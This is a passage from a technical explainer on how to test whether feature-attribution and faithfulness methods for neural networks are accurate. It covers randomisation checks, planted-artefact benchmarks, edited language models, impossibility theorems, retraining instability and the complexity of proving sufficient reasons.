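A more basic problem is that noise scores very well on this test. Researchers often compare heatmaps by structural similarity, which depends on whether they vary together from pixel to pixel. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that independent random maps have close to the lowest possible similarity, which counts as the best result. Gradients in deep networks closely resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

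Randomising from the top also leaves part of the model intact. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ ignores a pixel, then so does $f$, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful heatmap gives that pixel zero both before and after someone randomises $g$, and the similarity between the two maps is then correct.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong when the weights above them are randomised. Suppose two neurons feed into the same neuron, and one is ten times as active as the other. If their weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the more active neuron still makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which copy a layer's input directly to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, the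 scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. The model had changed only a little, so its explanation should not have changed much either.

In a comparison by Binder and colleagues, Guided Backprop did worse than the gradient methods under randomisation but much better on a removal test that covered regions with blurred patches. Several versions of LRP, a method that passes the score back through the layers according to how much each neuron contributed, showed the same pattern. Removal tests have faults too, so the comparison can't settle which ranking is right. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a method responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that do.

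Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. The other doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

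Here $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the explanations before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of their values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over their range. By this measure Guided Backprop did better than the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 result. In a few settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below random attributions.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of each version of the test. A reliable test gives steady results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the repaired versions usually scored higher than the original. Every attribution method's explanations changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test, including Guided Backprop, which had failed it in 2018. Whether a method passes depends on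 how much change the tester requires.

### Planting evidence in the training data

Randomisation shows whether an explanation depends on the model. To test whether the explanation identifies the right features, researchers need a model that uses features they chose. They could design a dataset in which every dog stands in front of one kind of background and every bird in front of another. But a network trained on it might still recognise the animals instead of the backgrounds, so a heatmap that highlights the dog isn't necessarily wrong.

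Training only rewards a network for getting the labels right, and here it can do that from the animal, the background or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked an earlier dataset of this kind in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A network trained on it could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could show that a heatmap highlighting the dog was wrong.

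Their solution is to spoil the original evidence. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that relies only on the original picture can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

If $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and the original picture doesn't help predict them. The researchers then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive. A network can do better than guessing only by using the artefact.

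Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of easily confused bird species. They trained 100 networks, each with one of five artefacts added to its pictures: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or colour. About 70 of the networks classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. With 200 test pictures, a network that ignored the artefact would have less than one chance in $10^{40}$ of doing that well.

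They scored each heatmap by the share of its attribution that fell on the region $F$ where the artefact could appear:

$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

The score should be close to 100%, but no method reached that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with about 40% for a random heatmap. Each method's score also depended on the artefact, so a method that reliably finds watermarks might miss a change in brightness.

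Choosing the region takes care because a model can use the absence of a cue. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network may label a picture negative because the top edge is bare. A heatmap that highlights the bare edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where an artefact could have appeared, which earlier tests often didn't do.

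Even high accuracy doesn't quite justify expecting 100% of the attribution to fall inside the watermark region, because accuracy shows what the network's decisions depend on, while an attribution describes its score. Suppose the score is $3w + b$, where $w$ is 1 if there is a watermark and −1 if there isn't, and $b$ is some property of the bird between −1 and 1. A positive score means a positive label. The watermark always outweighs the bird property, so the model is never wrong. But at $w = b = 1$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 3 to the watermark and 1 to the bird property. A quarter of the attribution falls outside the watermark region, even though it describes the score correctly.

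A network trained on random labels is unlikely to develop such a dependence on the bird, though it might if it memorises the training pictures. A tester could measure the dependence by swapping the bird, keeping the watermark, and seeing how much the network's output changes. Without that check, a score of 69% probably reflects mostly errors by SHAP, but the exact share is unknown.

### Cutting connections and setting weights by hand

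Another way to be sure which parts of an image a model uses is to control which parts can reach the output. The network with the blind strip blocked the bottom of a picture, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, blocked whole photographs. They arranged four photographs in a square and tested whether the heatmap for one of them would stay inside it.

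An earlier version of this test fed the whole square of four photographs to an ordinary network and assumed that only the photograph of a terrier could support the label "terrier". But when the square held two breeds of dog, the second dog affected the terrier score, so a heatmap that marked both dogs may have been right. In the new version, called DiFull, each photograph passes through the filters separately and has its own classifier at the end, so the other three can't influence its score.

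DiFull measures the share of positive attribution, $A^+$, that falls inside the right photograph:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{photograph}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{square}} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and a heatmap spread evenly over the square scores 1/4. Rao and colleagues made the test harder by putting the same class in two opposite corners. This catches methods that highlight anything resembling a terrier, even when the network didn't use it. Some methods did highlight the disconnected animal.

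They also found that some of the apparent differences between methods came from comparing them at different depths. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers of a network, which is easier than explaining the score all the way back to the pixels. When they applied the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared.

DiFull can identify impossible attributions but can't confirm that an attribution is correct. A heatmap that highlighted a single arbitrary pixel in the right photograph would score 1. The researchers also concede that typical networks aren't divided like this. In a milder version, DiPart, each photograph keeps its own classifier, but some information can leak in from neighbouring photographs. For networks whose classifiers each see only a small area, the results were very similar to DiFull's, which suggests that they don't depend on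 separating the photographs completely.

AttributionLab, a test environment from 2023, goes further by setting the weights by hand as well as designing the data. The model isn't trained, so it can't learn some other way to get the labels right. The idea is that a method that fails on a fully understood model is hard to trust on any other.

The two-sensor alarm shows what hand-set weights can and can't settle. For inputs of 0 or more, a network with a single non-linear step is enough to build it:

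$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

If we add a third sensor, $x_3$, with a weight of zero, any attribution that gives it a nonzero score is definitely wrong. But at $(1, 1, 1)$, the gradient and occlusion still give zero to all three sensors. Those zeros are accurate, as before, yet both methods would fail a test of whether they find the features the model uses. Even when we know all the weights, we still have to decide what the scores should mean.

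### Can a metric pick the better explanation?

The same strategy works for metrics. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) proposed to collect pairs of explanations in which one is more faithful than the other, and count how often a metric gives the more faithful one a better score. They call this rate *diagnosticity*. For a metric $F$ on which higher is better,

$$D(F) = P\bigl(F(u) > F(v) \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\bigr)$$

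A metric that scored explanations at random would get about 0.5. A tie counts as a miss, because $F(u)$ has to be strictly greater.

Suppose two models, both set by hand, each read three sensors, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and all three sensors are on. The first model sets off an alarm if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is on, and the second only if both are. Neither model uses $x_3$, so an explanation that names $x_1$ is better than one that names $x_3$.

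| Model | Comprehensiveness of $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ | Sufficiency of $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either sensor is enough | 0 and 0, a tie | 0 and 1, prefers $\{x_1\}$ |
| Both sensors must be on | 1 and 0, prefers $\{x_1\}$ | 1 and 1, a tie |

Over the two models, both metrics have a diagnosticity of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, although neither ever scores the wrong explanation above the right one. The result also depends on the mix of models. With more either-or alarms, sufficiency would look like the better metric.

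For attributions, Chan and colleagues used random scores as the less faithful explanation. Random scores are convenient but make for an easy test, since a useful metric also has to separate a good attribution from one that is plausible but wrong. The method doesn't work for explanations in words, because random text isn't an explanation.

### Editing what a language model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce two plausible explanations of which only one fits the model. They make one copy of a language model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another copy treat London as the capital, then ask both, "Is Paris the capital of France?" Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons, so "No, because London is the capital of France" is a plausible explanation that is unfaithful to the Berlin copy. A good metric should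 score it lower for that copy than the explanation that mentions Berlin.

They tested seven metrics for such worded explanations on two models with 7 and 9 billion weights, Qwen and Gemma. Five of the metrics apply to explanations that a model gives before its answer:

- *Early answering* cuts the explanation short.
- *Filler tokens* replaces it with dots.
- *Adding mistakes* puts errors into it.
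- *Paraphrasing* rewords it.
- *CC-SHAP* compares the Shapley values of the input words for the answer with those for the explanation.

If cutting, erasing or corrupting an explanation changes the model's confidence in its answer a lot, the metric counts the explanation as faithful. For paraphrasing it is the other way round, because new wording shouldn't matter. These are the diagnosticity scores for Qwen, followed by Gemma:

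| Metric | Checking a fact | Counting objects | Reasoning in several steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

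No metric did significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning. There were only 200 such questions, so a metric had to be right on roughly 57% of them to reach significance, and the test could have missed a small real advantage. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric overall, but it rarely scored far above 0.5.

On Gemma, the filler-token metric did worse than chance, usually giving a higher score to the explanation that belonged to the other copy. One possible reason is that a statement contradicting the edited fact disrupts the model, so deleting it changes the model's confidence more than deleting the faithful explanation does. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that some of the differences between the two models may come from truncated explanations, which can be nonsensical and unlike anything the model saw in training. Removal tests that delete pixels have the same out-of-distribution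 problem.

Two other metrics scored between 0 and 0.08. One checks whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. The other inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. The low scores mostly reflect ties, because both metrics are coarse and usually rate the two explanations the same. On fact-checking, a yes-or-no version of the filler-token metric scored 0.008 for Qwen, while the version that measures how much the model's confidence changes scored 0.824.

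On a fourth task, analogies, the editing often failed. Researchers can check an edit by testing whether the model predicts the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It did so for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP scored 0.318 for Qwen and 0.939 for Gemma on this task, but these scores are weak evidence about CC-SHAP if the testers mislabelled many of the pairs.

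The main experiments "edited" the models only by putting the false fact in the prompt, with a request to use it, and left the weights unchanged. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with a method that does change the weights, and report that the two sets of scores agree closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on fact-checking. But that correlation depends on two metrics that score near zero under both methods. For the other six, it is about −0.37. Filler tokens, the best metric when the fact was in the prompt, fell from 0.824 to 0.459 when the weights were changed. Six scores are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support the claim that the editing method hardly matters.

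To see whether size matters, the researchers ran four of the metrics on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. Paraphrasing, the best of the four at most tasks, scored as follows:

| Task | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a fact | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.754 |
| Counting objects | 0.741 | 0.847 | 0.936 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.615 |
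| Analogies | 0.711 | 0.582 | 0.396 |

On the three tasks where the edits mostly worked, paraphrasing did best on the largest model, where it did beat chance on multi-step reasoning. But the filler-token metric got steadily worse on object counting as models grew, falling from 0.330 to 0.084, and Zaman and Srivastava found no uniform trend across metrics and tasks. The edits also seemed to work better in larger models, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate labels for the pairs rather than from a better-performing metric.

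### From a built model to a trained one

A failure on a built model is easier to interpret than a success. If a method highlights a photograph that can't affect the score, the general claim that it highlights only what the network uses is false. The method might still do well on the network a hospital uses, but the hospital needs separate evidence for that. A success shows that the method can work under conditions the tester chose.

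How far either result applies to other models and data has to be tested, and the experiments so far give reasons for caution. Guided Backprop failed the randomisation test on ordinary photographs but passed it on pairs of photographs. After randomisation, Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of the bird, but its results on film reviews changed almost completely. Of the five metrics for explanations that come before the answer, filler tokens did best at checking facts with Qwen and worst with Gemma, a model of similar size. If results vary this much among fairly small models, a good score on one is weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

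Built models also tend to be easier to explain, because a planted watermark sits in a known place and alone determines the label. A network trained on real X-rays probably combines many weak signs, some of which duplicate each other. Gradients, occlusion and comprehensiveness already give zeros for duplicated evidence in the alarm example. A method could therefore find every watermark and still misjudge how much each of twenty faint shadows contributed to a network's output.

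Researchers can more safely apply what they learn from a built model to real ones if they use it to predict something they can check on a real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different kind of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to break down a model's internal activity into a few meaningful components at a time. On artificial data with known components, three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which might have looked like success if the components had been unknown, but they recovered only 7 to 9% of the components.

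If the same thing happens in real models, then trained autoencoders should have little advantage over ones with important parts fixed at random. In a test on real activity, the random versions came close on all three measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the components were, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few components, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the model's behaviour through them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that even when the language model itself had random weights, autoencoders trained on it could get interpretability scores similar to those for a fully trained model. These experiments make it hard to dismiss the artificial result as a quirk of artificial data, but they don't prove that autoencoders recover only 7 to 9% of the components in a real model, since nobody has a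 list of those.

Developers can test attributions in a similar way using their own model and data. A hospital that worries about printed markers could add markers to its X-rays, shuffle the labels as Zhou and colleagues did, train a copy of its network on the altered data, and check whether the heatmaps highlight the markers. If they don't, the hospital shouldn't use the same heatmap method to rule out that the original network relies on markers. If they do, it has decent evidence that the method can reveal reliance on markers of that kind, but very little evidence that it can reveal reliance on a difference in brightness between two scanners.

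## How much does a correctly computed attribution tell you about the model?

Suppose a hospital's software computes Shapley values exactly, from a baseline that everyone accepts. Each number is then correct by its own definition. But a doctor usually wants to know something else, such as whether the risk score would change if the patient's blood pressure were slightly lower. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for many classes of model, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of answering such questions better than by guessing.

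The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs, which may be the training data or a single input such as a black image. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, each feature $x_i$ gets the attribution it would have if $f_i$ were the whole model.

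SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not. The proof uses the common version of SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the present ones. Software may only approximate this version. Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP, which works from samples, matches the exact Shapley values only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

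### Same attribution, different behaviour

Imagine a lender whose model has one feature, $x$, the number of years an applicant's oldest account has been open. The applicant has $x = 3$, and the baseline is 0. With a single feature, completeness leaves no choice: the attribution has to be $f(3) - f(0)$, whether it comes from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other complete method. Here are four models the lender might have, each made of straight lines that meet at $x = 2$:

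| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 3 | Score at 4 | Attribution | Effect of one more year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Up 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Down 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| D | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −3 | Up 1 |

Models A, B and C all have an attribution of 3, but an extra year helps the applicant under A, hurts under B and makes no difference under C. Model D agrees with A from two years upward but has an attribution of −3. All four attributions are correct, but they compare the score at three years with the score at zero, while the applicant is asking about the score at four.

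Because the attribution method is linear, the example extends to models with many features. If a model is the sum of one such function per feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis might be that another year raises the score, and the alternative that it lowers it. The user sees the attribution $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability $h(\phi)$. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ are the sets of models for which the null and the alternative are true, the quality of this rule is

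$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f,x))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f,x))$$

Specificity is the chance of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when it is false. Each is defined with an infimum, so it is the worst case over the models in its set.

Model A satisfies the null hypothesis and model B the alternative, but the user sees a 3 either way. A rule that rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time on seeing a 3 is right about A 70% of the time and right about B 30% of the time. Changing the 30% only moves accuracy from one model to the other, so

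$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the model also gets a total of 1.

The general theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, as 0 lies outside the range from 2 to 4. For any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, the class of possible models must also include models that show each behaviour near the input and then follow straight lines of any slope further away. Varying the slopes can give the attribution any value, so the class contains a model for every combination of local behaviour and attribution.

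The "class" means all the models that the user can't rule out beforehand. Someone who knows that the score is a straight line can rule out B, C and D, and an attribution of 3 then implies a slope of exactly 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to linear models. It also doesn't apply to very small changes if the user switches to the gradient, which is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients still don't. But it doesn't show how the score changes for an applicant who waits ten years.

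### Do trained networks behave like the counterexamples?

A worst case over a class of models may be rare among the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove an average-case result for the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve around zero. For certain baselines, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and half of these models. Take $a = 1$ and $n = 2$, with a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. The score at 1 is 0 and its baseline average is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64, although the slope is +1. (The proof needs a baseline that averages zero, as this one does, but the published statement leaves that condition out.)

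The researchers also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five are tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three contain small images of digits, clothing and the objects in CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then tested whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature increases the output, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the outputs.

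SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on images.

The image results are less worrying than they sound, because each feature was a single pixel and people read heatmaps by region. The tables are a better test, since someone might ask about a single column. But SHAP compares an applicant with the training data as a whole, while the experiment tested a 10% change, so the results probably reflect a mismatch between the method and the question more than a calculation error. People do use SHAP to answer such questions, though, as the researchers in the clinical-trial study did.

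Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that the theorem concerns SHAP's value at a single point. In their example, the model adds a cosine wave in $x_1$ to a sine wave in $x_2$. The attribution of $x_1$ is zero wherever the cosine crosses zero, even though the model uses $x_1$. Computing the attribution at many values of $x_1$ shows the whole curve. For the lender's model B, the attributions at 2, 3 and 4 years are 4, 3 and 2, so the fall is obvious.

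That is right, though the user could have learned the same thing by running the model at four years. The approach is also reliable only for models without interactions, where each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, which sums one function per feature, and trusting SHAP if that model matches the network's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. Reproducing the predictions is better evidence, because equal accuracy shows only that some model can do the task without interactions, not that the network does. Additive models, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, often do well on tabular data but fall far behind on images and text.

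### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question first and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. For the lender's applicant, one query at $x = 4$ is enough.

Questions about a whole range of values take more queries, and the answer is only certain if there is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output ever moves by $\varepsilon$ or more when a feature changes by up to $\delta$. If it does so at some point, it must also have moved a little at every point within $\varepsilon/L$ of that one. A random query lands in this zone with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. For $p$ features that vary together, the chance that $n$ random queries find the zone is

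$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \Bigl(1 - \Bigl(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{p}\Bigr)^{n}$$

with no false alarms. For a 1% movement in the output, a 5% change in the feature and $L = 1$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a 90% chance takes about 22,000 queries, which the paper rounds to 20,000.

The formula underestimates the number of queries needed when the output peaks at a corner of the range, because most of the zone then falls outside it. Ten features would then need about 22 million random queries. A regular grid avoids this problem. Three evenly spaced values per feature leave no gap wide enough to hide a 1% movement, so $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ queries are enough to answer the question with certainty. With 20 features, a grid with the same spacing takes 3.5 billion queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no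 method can avoid this exponential growth if it has to work for every model in the class.

### Where complexity comes in

The theorem assumes a class of models that is complex enough, and even quite small networks meet this assumption. Model B, for example, is $2x - 3\max(0,\ x - 2)$, which a network can compute with a single non-linear step. A scorecard that gives a fixed number of points per year is too simple. Once a class meets the assumption, adding weights can't make the result worse, because the attribution already guarantees nothing better than guessing. The theorem is therefore a reason for concern when a lender replaces a linear scorecard with a neural network, but not when the lender replaces a network with one a thousand times larger.

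The number of direct queries needed depends on how many features vary together and how steep the model can be. It doesn't depend on the number of weights, although each query to a larger model takes more compute. If $L$ is 10 instead of 1, the grid needs 26 values per feature, or about 140 trillion queries for ten features. A larger model isn't necessarily steeper, but an auditor who can't establish a limit on steepness has to assume a high one.

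### Retraining can change the explanation

When developers retrain a model, the new version may give the same predictions with a different explanation. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that when only the random seed changed, 40 to 60% of the most important units differed between copies of the same text model. In *Agree to Disagree* (2021), deep networks learned different features depending on the seed, the order of the training data and the dropout rate, but support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of model, did not.

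Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, meaning they rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches each model's own attributions, a stable ranking is the same for every retrained model, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order (this is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP). Suppose one trained model gives income a higher attribution than debt, and another gives debt the higher one. Any single ranking that orders the two must contradict one of the models, so it can't be faithful to both.

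The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Most of the content is in the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of collinear features. (The paper also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist. They can, and SHAP has both.)

This result is about whether attributions agree across models, which doesn't show whether they are accurate for any one model. If income mattered more in the first model and debt in the second, a correct method should rank them differently. An edge detector would give the same output for both models because it ignores the model.

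To see how often rankings change, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked features by average absolute SHAP value, which measures importance across a whole dataset rather than for single predictions. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one correlated pair of features, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which mattered more. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more. Part of that increase arises because more features make more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable.

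Correlation alone doesn't cause instability. In loan data from Lending Club, three correlated pairs of features kept the same order because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. But in a breast cancer dataset, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement of cell nuclei were nearly interchangeable, and they swapped places in 48% of comparisons.

On the same breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable for neural networks and 37% for XGBoost. Some instability can come from the explanation software, since *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP estimates vary with the random sample even for a fixed model. When Caraker and colleagues checked this by explaining one network 20 times, only 11% of pairs were unstable. Each retraining also used a different split between training and test data, and keeping the split fixed reduced the XGBoost figure to 23%.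 This is one small dataset, and the two kinds of model used different SHAP software, so the results don't establish that more complex models have less stable explanations. More training data may make explanations more stable, as Poiret and colleagues found in work cited by *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026).

The type of model may affect an explanation more than the seed does. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5. The rankings were mostly similar for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one illustration, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions rank first in one explanation and age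 ranks first in the other. Both explanations can be correct, because models that give the same yes-or-no answers can still compute their scores differently.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting a tie when features are interchangeable. For the perimeter and area measurements, disagreement fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25 models and zero with averages of 50. The zero probably means little, because they had only 50 models to average and by their own formula they needed about 120.

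Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. In a simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. Averaging over the 25 gives each applicant a single answer, but that answer describes a typical model of that kind rather than the one the lender used. The rejection notice has to give the factors the lender actually scored, so the lender needs an accurate explanation of the model that made the decision, even if retraining would have changed the main reason.

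## What would it cost to prove an explanation correct?

A lender that must give accurate reasons for a model's decision might want a proof instead of a test score. It would first need a claim that is either true or false, and a list of attributions isn't such a claim. Researchers who work on proofs mostly use a *sufficient reason*, which is a set of features that keeps the prediction the same if those features are held fixed while all the others change within a stated range. If a past delinquency and a short credit history are a sufficient reason for a refusal, no permitted change to the rest of the application would have led to approval.

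Write $x_S$ for the applicant's own values on the features in the set $S$, and $z_{\bar S}$ for some permitted values of the others. If $f$ is the predicted label, $S$ is a sufficient reason when

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every permitted } z$$

Suppose an alarm rings if sensor 1 is on, or if sensors 2 and 3 are both on, and at the moment all three are on. Sensor 1 is a sufficient reason, because the alarm rings whatever the other two do. Sensors 2 and 3 together are also a sufficient reason. Sensor 2 alone is not sufficient, because the alarm stops if the other two switch off. The full input is always sufficient, so giving all three sensors as the reason is useless. Researchers therefore look for either the *smallest* sufficient set, here sensor 1, or a *subset-minimal* one, which stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Sensors 2 and 3 together are subset-minimal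 but not the smallest.

### Checking every case

The obvious way to check a sufficient reason is to try every combination of the free features. Ten on-off features give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases, which are easy to check, and twenty give about a million. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides a standard-size photograph into 196 patches. If each patch can be shown or hidden, there are about $10^{59}$ cases, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about $3 \times 10^{42}$ years. Fixing a quarter of the patches still leaves about $10^{44}$ cases.

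Some models have shortcuts for checking whether a set of fixed features is sufficient to guarantee the prediction. For a linear model, a tester can set each free feature to the value that counts most against the prediction and run the model once. For a decision tree, the tester can discard the branches that contradict the fixed features and check whether all the remaining leaves have the same label. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examined which models allow such shortcuts, and its results for neural networks were discouraging.

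Their results use the standard classes of difficulty from computer science. Roughly, a problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size.

- *NP-complete* problems resemble a large sudoku, where anyone can quickly check a finished grid but may need a long search to find one. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most researchers believe that none exists.
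- *coNP-complete* problems are the mirror image. One altered input that flips the prediction is enough to refute an explanation, but there is no known fast way to prove that no such input exists.
- *Σ2P-complete* problems put one search inside another. The outer search looks for a set of features, and each candidate needs a coNP check. Even with a machine that did every check instantly, the outer search could still be as hard as an NP-complete problem.
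- *NP^PP-hard* problems are at least as hard as a search in which each candidate needs a count, such as whether 95% of all possible changes keep the prediction.

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Checking one is coNP-complete for neural networks. Someone can build a network whose prediction changes exactly when the other features solve a given logic puzzle, so proving that the reason is sufficient means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

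The difficulty also depends on what "permitted" means. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, who also train networks to output sufficient reasons themselves, distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of sufficient reason | The prediction has to stay the same when the other features | Checking one set for a neural network | Finding the smallest set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | take one fixed set of stand-in values | One run of the model | NP-complete |
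| Robust | take any values in a stated range | coNP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Probabilistic | take random values, with at least a stated probability | Needs a count of the cases | NP^PP-hard |

Anyone can check a baseline sufficient reason with little compute on a model of any size, but it has all the problems of choosing a baseline. A robust sufficient reason doesn't require choosing a single baseline, but it is far harder to check.

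Decision trees are easier, though not in every respect. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest robust set is NP-complete for a tree but tractable for a linear model. Exact counting is tractable for trees but as hard for linear models as for neural networks.

Accepting a set that is only close to the smallest doesn't help much in the worst case. Returning all $n$ features already gives a set at most $n$ times as large as the smallest non-empty sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues proved that, for baseline and probabilistic reasons, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon > 0$.

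A lender that only wants a correct and reasonably short explanation can avoid this search. It starts with every feature fixed, then tries freeing them one at a time, leaving each one free if the guarantee still holds. For robust reasons, this gives a subset-minimal set after one check per feature, though the result depends on the order. In the alarm example, starting with sensor 1 leaves sensors 2 and 3 fixed, while starting with sensor 3 leaves only sensor 1 fixed. The whole procedure is fast on a decision tree, but on a neural network every step requires solving a coNP-complete problem.

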